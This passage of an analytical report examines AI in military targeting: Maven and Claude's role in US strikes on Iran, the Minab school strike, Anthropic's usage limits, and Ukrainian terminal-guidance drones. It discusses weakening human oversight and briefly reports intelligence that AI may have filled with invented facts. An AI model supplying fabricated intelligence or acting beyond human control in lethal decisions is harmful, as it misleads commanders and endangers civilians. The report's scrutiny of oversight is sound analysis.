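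Maven's role is clearer in one early attack. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in Syria. Most of the surveillance was on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said the three were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

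If Barakat is telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people wrongly judged it to be a threat. But without Maven they would probably not have seen the vehicle in time to attack it. A program that only detects things can therefore lead to more civilian deaths, even when every detection is correct, if it adds to the number of hurried decisions.

### The 1,000 targets

Reports on the war with Iran use the figure of 1,000 targets to mean different things. Georgia Tech's article, quoting the Washington Post, says American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Manson told GZERO Media that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 a day with them.

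If the 1,000 suggestions and the 1,000 strikes were the same targets, people accepted nearly everything the software proposed. No published record shows whether they were. Planners had been preparing targets in Iran for years, and according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* they reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. So on the first day Maven may mostly have ranked existing targets. In that case, the people who built the lists had already selected many of the targets Maven suggested.

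The figure of 5,000 a day is a capacity, equal to one target every 17 seconds, compared with one every 86 seconds at the old rate, although many people can work through a list at once. The actual pace of attack was much lower. The research institute CSIS estimated, according to Newsmax, that it settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. If Maven had produced 5,000 candidates on a day when forces attacked 500, people or software would have set aside nine in ten of them. Officers might have chosen carefully among the alternatives, as at level 2, or read only the first few pages of a ranked list.

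Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. "Supported" can mean anything from finding a launcher on a satellite picture to displaying an aircraft's position.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that the software helped staff process large amounts of information and that people made the final decisions about what to attack and when. Manson accepts that commanders make the final decisions, but thinks the process leading up to them has become so fast that staff are losing the ability to check it. She describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system, came round to it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. He could see little about why the system had flagged them.

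His story fits the experiments, in which people checked a machine less after a run of good advice. But it is one man's experience, relayed by a reporter, and it leaves out how often he clicked something else. His "accept" may also have meant only that a target should go forward to another officer. His haste would then matter less if the next officer looked at the evidence, and more if that officer assumed the first man had already done so.

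### How a school became a target

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and a pharmacy next to it. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

By March a preliminary American inquiry had found that the United States carried out the attack, according to two officials who spoke to The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). The Pentagon then began a formal investigation, in which investigators were to interview everyone from the planners to those who fired (Michigan Public, 2026). Central Command received the findings in April, Egypt Independent reports. The Pentagon had still not published them in late October, so what is known of them comes from officials talking to reporters. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries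 the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a hostile account of a Bloomberg story, says that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the elections of 3 November.

Their accounts agree that the main cause was outdated information in the American target database. The building had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and the database still listed it that way. Yet The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that satellite pictures show the change, with new separate entrances appearing between mid-2015 and early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017.

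An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the database planners used for targeting. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule. According to the Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times but never updated its entry.

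Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts to verify old intelligence again, and that people ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The sources thought this contributed directly to the attack. American procedure also includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out for this strike.

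### What AI contributed to the Minab strike

In a September 2026 letter, three Democratic senators cited public reports that an "AI-targeting platform" had relied on outdated data at Minab. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, which covers the letter, notes that nothing the senators released independently establishes that it did. Several claims are circulating, and the evidence for them varies.

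| Claim | Evidence by late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI system decided on the attack by itself | None |
| AI mistook the school for a military building in a picture | None; the known error was in a database entry |
| Maven recommended the site as a target | Bloomberg reported it, but the official inquiry is unpublished |
| AI-assisted planning was too fast for people to find the error | Officials reportedly listed haste and heavy reliance on AI among the causes |

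The third claim comes from a Bloomberg report that EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites. David Petraeus, a retired general, told a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This was an opinion, but nobody has produced evidence against it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, despite its title, says the available reporting does not show that AI decided to attack a school.

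Even if Maven recommended the target, that would not by itself make the software the cause. Staff drawing up the list by hand from the same database would have found the same entry and might also have chosen it. In 1999, a wrong location in the records led American aircraft to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

The claim about haste is more plausible, though the evidence is mixed. Staff had years to correct the entry and did not, so extra time alone would not have guaranteed a correction. But the reported alerts identified exactly what to check, and people preparing hundreds of targets for the first day of a war have little time to follow up. If CNN's sources are right, staff went ahead despite software warnings about the data, so the problem was not that they trusted a machine too much.

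Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. At Minab, such a comparison might have turned up the school. But it would have produced one more alert, and would have saved the children only if someone had been required to resolve that alert before the strike.

### The hearing in September

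On 16 September 2026, witnesses at a hearing on AI targeting told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission is a body of the House of Representatives that holds hearings but does not write laws.

The Pentagon says that commanders always make the final decision, and its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This doesn't answer the witnesses, who doubted that human approval is enough. An artillery targeter who clicks "accept" every few seconds fits the Pentagon's description. To address the criticism, the department would have to say how long its officers spent on each target in Iran, what they saw, and how many proposals they rejected.

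Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons made a similar request in their letter. They wanted inspectors general to have unrestricted access to the records of Minab and of a second reported incident, in which American forces called off an operation after Special Operations Command Pacific had distributed intelligence that may have contained facts invented by AI. The cancellation suggests that somebody checked in time, though the senators gave no details. They also criticised a Pentagon strategy that, in their view, treats rules for governing AI as obstacles to adopting it faster.

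### Anthropic's limit

Anthropic was willing to let the military use Claude inside Maven, but it demanded that nobody use the model for fully automated strikes or for tracking American citizens. The Pentagon objected, and Newsmax reports that the arrangement is ending, with Google, OpenAI and xAI as possible replacements. On the five-level scale, Anthropic would let Claude advise at levels 2 and 3, where nothing happens until a person acts, and would certainly not let it take part at level 5. Level 4 is less clear, because a supervisor who can abort an attack still has some part in it. Claude might do the same work whether its use is permitted or forbidden. If it puts vehicle 17 at the top of a list and an officer then decides whether to attack, the ranking is advice, but if another program sends a missile at whatever is at the top, the same ranking selects the target. The difference depends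 on what the military connects to Claude's output, so Anthropic needed a condition on use and could not rely on the model's design alone. The condition does not require careful approval, so it permits the targeter's "accept, accept, accept" as long as the attack waits for him or for somebody above him.

### Which level Maven fits

No published account puts Maven at level 4 or 5. In every reported use, a person had to act before an attack could happen, and at Barisha the commander had to call for it. Under the Pentagon's directive, all of these uses count as semi-autonomous at most.

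For planned attacks, such as those on the first day in Iran, the workflow looks most like level 2. Planners had many possible targets, the software put them in order, and commanders decided which to attack and when. In one respect it was closer to level 1, because people had placed many of the targets in the database long before. The Minab school was apparently one of these. The earlier human selection did not prevent the attack on the school, because the people who approved it in 2026 had not made the original judgement and apparently did not know that it was out of date.

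For targets that appear during an operation, level 3 is often the better description. The artillery targeter saw proposals rather than a set of vehicles to compare, and he had little evidence for refusing any of them. At Barisha, too, the software pointed out a single vehicle to the commander. He had more to decide than the targeter, because the software had only detected the vehicle and he had to work out for himself whether it was a threat.

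The growth in capacity pushes Maven from level 2 towards level 3 without any change in the rules. A commander can compare fifty targets herself, but her staff have to sort a list of 5,000 for her, and the faster they accept the software's suggestions, the more of her choice they have already made. She may still choose among the few targets that reach her. But if nobody below her rejected anything, she is also the first person to check those targets, and she sees less of the original evidence than the targeter who clicked "accept".

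## Ukrainian drones: the pilot picks the target and software completes the attack

In the American operations, software helped find targets and people then carried out the attacks. With many small Ukrainian drones, a pilot picks a vehicle or building on live video and hands over the controls, and software flies the drone into it. This is level 1 as long as the software only flies the drone.

### Why software flies the last stretch

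Most of these are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from a camera on board. They carry explosives and destroy themselves on impact. Jammers fill their radio frequencies with noise, so the drones stop receiving commands and often crash. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A pilot therefore tends to lose the drone just before it would hit. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even a working link may lag by two or three seconds, while a lorry at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

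Pilots can get around jamming by steering the drone through a fibre-optic cable. They can also choose the target while the drone is outside the jammer's range and let a small computer on board finish the flight.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test of one such computer, the Underdog module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The pilot placed a white square over a black car on his screen, and a window opened with a steadied close-up. He selected "pixel lock", the word "ENGAGE" appeared, and he took his hands off the controls. The drone dived at the moving car until he took over and turned it away. The module doesn't check what it locks on to, so when the camera swung round to the van where the pilot was sitting, the option to lock on to it also appeared on his screen.

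The pilot decides what the object is and when to hand control to the software. With VGI-9, another widely used system, the pilot can still adjust the drone's course after the lock if the link is working, for example to hit a tank where its armour is thinner.

Underdog modules at first took control 400 metres from the target, and by the summer of 2025 they could do so from 2,000 metres. The longer range defeats more jammers but makes the target harder to identify. With the same camera and zoom, a car at 2,000 metres looks a fifth as wide as it does at 400. A pilot who locks on at 2,000 metres has to decide from that smaller image, while one who flies all the way by hand sees the car more clearly as he approaches and can turn away if it proves to be an ambulance.

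### Three functions that reports run together

In September 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry and Brave1, a defence technology cluster, tested guidance modules from seven companies. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, "detect and acquire" a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. LB.ua (2026) writes that the drone had to acquire the target "independently", and RBC-Ukraine wrote in its headline that the drone finds the target itself. None of the three accounts makes clear whether a pilot marked the vehicle, which would put the trial at level 1, or the drone picked it out of the landscape, which is part of what a level 5 weapon does. The ministry says that a human still decides to carry out a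 strike, which is consistent with either.

| Function | Level | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flies to an object that the pilot marked | 1 | In regular use |
| Highlights possible targets for the pilot | 2 | In some use, on an unknown scale |
| Searches an area and attacks what it finds | 5 | Companies have developed parts of it; officials and the press report Russian use, but often leave open who chose the target |

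The evidence is strongest for software that guides a drone to a target the pilot has marked. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Bondar estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 drone purchases to have AI guidance. NORDA alone had delivered more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025. However, The New York Times found that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most wounds. Russia has similar weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* mentions the Tyuvik, whose developers say it homes in on targets that operators have chosen.

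Highlighting is harder to assess. A module called ZIR can recognise infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks from about a kilometre away. A speaker quoted by Radio Svoboda in October 2026 said enthusiastically that AI puts a square round a target a kilometre away that "you" may not even see. A pilot who can't see the target must fly closer to check the square. If the software highlights only one object and he accepts it, he is at level 3. CSIS also writes that ZIR locks on to targets automatically. If it does so without the pilot's approval, it does more than highlight.

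The record is least certain for software that both searches for a target and attacks it. In March 2025 Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, told Nover that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). By the end of that year the Ukrainian company X-Drone had trained software to hunt for a stationary target, such as an oil-storage tank, and hit it without a pilot. But The New York Times still knew of no drone in the war that automated every step of a mission.

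Reports from 2026 describe Russian drones with more autonomy. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an American newspaper's report that a Russian drone guided entirely by an experimental AI system killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that dozens of Molniya drones able to work without constant contact with an operator appear in the Zaporizhzhia sector every day (UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*). The American analyst Rob Lee also says that Russia is using Molniya drones with AI there, but adds that automatic target recognition still makes many errors (UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*).

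The drones have probably become more independent, but the phrase "guided entirely by AI" leaves unclear who selected the target. If Russian staff programmed the drone to strike that petrol station, they selected the target and the software only guided the drone to it. If they sent the drone to look for vehicles or fuel tanks somewhere in the city, the software selected the target. Beskrestnov also described a drone from Crimea that located "a specific target" in a Ukrainian port by itself, which sounds more like software finding an object that people had already chosen.

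In May 2026 the Dutch company Fiducial Defense tested software in Ukraine that lets drones detect, track and automatically intercept objects in the air, as UNITED24 Media's *Dutch Company FIDUCIAL Defense Tests AI Drone Target Acquisition System in Ukraine* reports. If such a drone attacks only uncrewed drones, Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defence against objects might allow it to work at level 4.

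### How often the drones hit

Bondar reports that guidance raises the share of attacks that hit from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures are estimates from interviews with Ukrainian officers and companies, not a count of flights. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed on them, but some of the companies sell guidance modules, so they have an interest in high figures.

The gain also depends on the pilot. CSIS puts the success rate of highly skilled pilots at 30–50% without guidance, so a rise to 70–80% would multiply their hits by 1.4 to 2.7, compared with the three to four that CSIS gives for drones in general. Its claim that one or two drones now achieve what once took eight or nine is probably not separate evidence, because an army needs an average of about eight drones per hit at a hit rate of 12% and 1.3 at 75%.

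A captain who integrates new technology in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade was less positive. He and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-guided weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both accounts could be right. A good pilot with a clear signal can aim at a tank's weak spot, while the software only has to bring the drone within what operators call a "reasonable radius". The software helps most where jamming would otherwise have brought the drone down.

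It is also unclear which flights the 70–80% figure covers. Suppose 100 drones take off, 40 get close enough for the pilot to lock on to a target, and 30 hit. The hit rate is 75% if only the flights that reached lock-on are counted, and 30% if all flights are.

The September trial at least gave all seven companies the same test, and six passed by hitting the vehicle two or more times in three attempts. But a module that hits half the time has an even chance of passing, and one that hits 70% of the time passes 78% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence of the exact hit rate. The published conditions do not mention jamming. The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, but it does not say how many drones were launched, so units may simply have flown ten times as many.

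All these figures measure whether a drone hit its target. A hit on a civilian car that the pilot mistook for a military one would count as a success.

### How Delta feeds the choice

Ukrainian forces often use Delta to send drones to the right place before pilots mark targets. Delta is a shared digital map that commanders and many soldiers can open on a phone or tablet. It takes in tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text a day. A part of Delta called VEZHA shows live video from reconnaissance drones, and software ranks feeds showing fighting or moving equipment above feeds of empty fields. Viewers log what they see, such as a tank, and each entry appears on the map with a screenshot.

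Zvook, a network of microphones, detects drones and missiles by their sound and usually shows them on Delta within 12 seconds. Griselda extracts places and events from intercepted Russian conversations. Drone crews can then fly to the location and check, which gives them evidence that did not come from the program.

When CSIS described VEZHA in early 2025, people still did most of the classifying. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Permits Partners to Develop AI Based on Its Own Data* reports that neural networks trained on battlefield footage now detect ground and air targets in Delta automatically. The level of an attack can therefore depend on whether an analyst or a program marked the target on the map, even though the pilot does the same things in both cases. The order of the video feeds also matters, because no one may ever see a launcher hidden beside a quiet field.

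The pilot may also have little to do with selecting the target. In one attack described by The New York Times, a surveillance drone had detected signs of a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses near the village of Borysivka. Jammers stopped another pilot's two attempts, so a pilot called Lipa got the assignment. He and his navigator compared the video with a map and agreed that they had the right building, but they could learn little from this about who was inside. For long-range attacks in Russia, the operator of a Lyutyi drone receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages from analysts he has never met. In both cases people select the target, but the person at the controls mainly confirms its location.

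### When the link fails

Lipa's drone lost contact with him during its dive and carried on into the wall of the building. The test pilot who chased the black car could turn his drone away each time only because his link still worked. A pilot can therefore abort an attack only while the link works, and the software exists largely to complete attacks when the link fails.

A locked drone attacks even if it loses its link, whereas a hand-flown one would probably miss. The pilot is then like the supervisor of a level 4 weapon whose radio has failed, except that he chose the target himself. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres and 72 seconds to cover 2,000. A bus can pull up beside the target in 18 seconds, and soldiers can climb out of the target and surrender in 72. The pilot has a duty to call off an attack that has become unlawful, but he can't do so without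 a link. A commander could reduce the danger by forbidding long-range locks near civilians, but would lose more drones to jammers.

The software could also follow the wrong object. The test with the black car took place in daylight with a clear view and only one vehicle, so the drone did not have to track the car through traffic or past parked cars. If the marked lorry drives behind a bus, the software has to identify which of the shapes that emerge is the lorry.

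Some systems are meant to find a target again after an interruption. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described a drone that searches for its target alone after an operator guides it to the area. He warned that an error on a long flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. If the software accepts any lorry instead of the one the pilot marked, the attack has moved to level 5. The pilot might not know this, because the screen may have gone blank.

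### Whether this is still full human control

The makers' case is that humans select the target, as a member of The Fourth Law's test team told NPR in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, compared the drones to calculators. The pilot picks a particular object, as he would with an ordinary fire-and-forget missile, and the Geneva description of autonomous weapons excludes both. With the software doing the difficult flying, the pilot may also be able to concentrate more on the picture.

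This is right about attacks in which the pilot actually identifies the object. He still has full choice of target and loses only some of his ability to change his mind. But guidance also lets more people make that choice. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use these drones in half an hour to a day. That is hardly long enough to learn to tell a military lorry from a civilian one at 2,000 metres.

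Critics worry that the same equipment could later be used to choose targets. A drone that has a camera and a computer and can finish an attack alone would need only one more program to mark the target itself. The Fourth Law's plan has five stages. The first is guidance to a marked target, and the third is automatic targeting. Eventually the pilot would only launch the drone and mark a point on the map. Azhnyuk calls it "not unthinkable" that drones will one day designate targets themselves. He argues that Ukraine will lose if Russia lets machines decide in microseconds while Ukraine waits minutes for people to decide.

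The Khartia captain thinks such weapons are much further away. He compares progress so far to being on the first floor of the Empire State Building. He is probably right about a drone that can reliably tell many kinds of target apart and rank them. But an unreliable autonomous weapon is much easier to build. An army that doesn't mind hitting the wrong vehicles could use one as soon as its software recognized targets some of the time.

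So humans can control the attacks today, but one software update would let the drones attack without that control. Outsiders might not notice the update. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it, which also makes it harder for investigators to work out from a wreck what the drone could do. The only record of whether a pilot or a program placed the square may be in the files of the unit that launched the drone.
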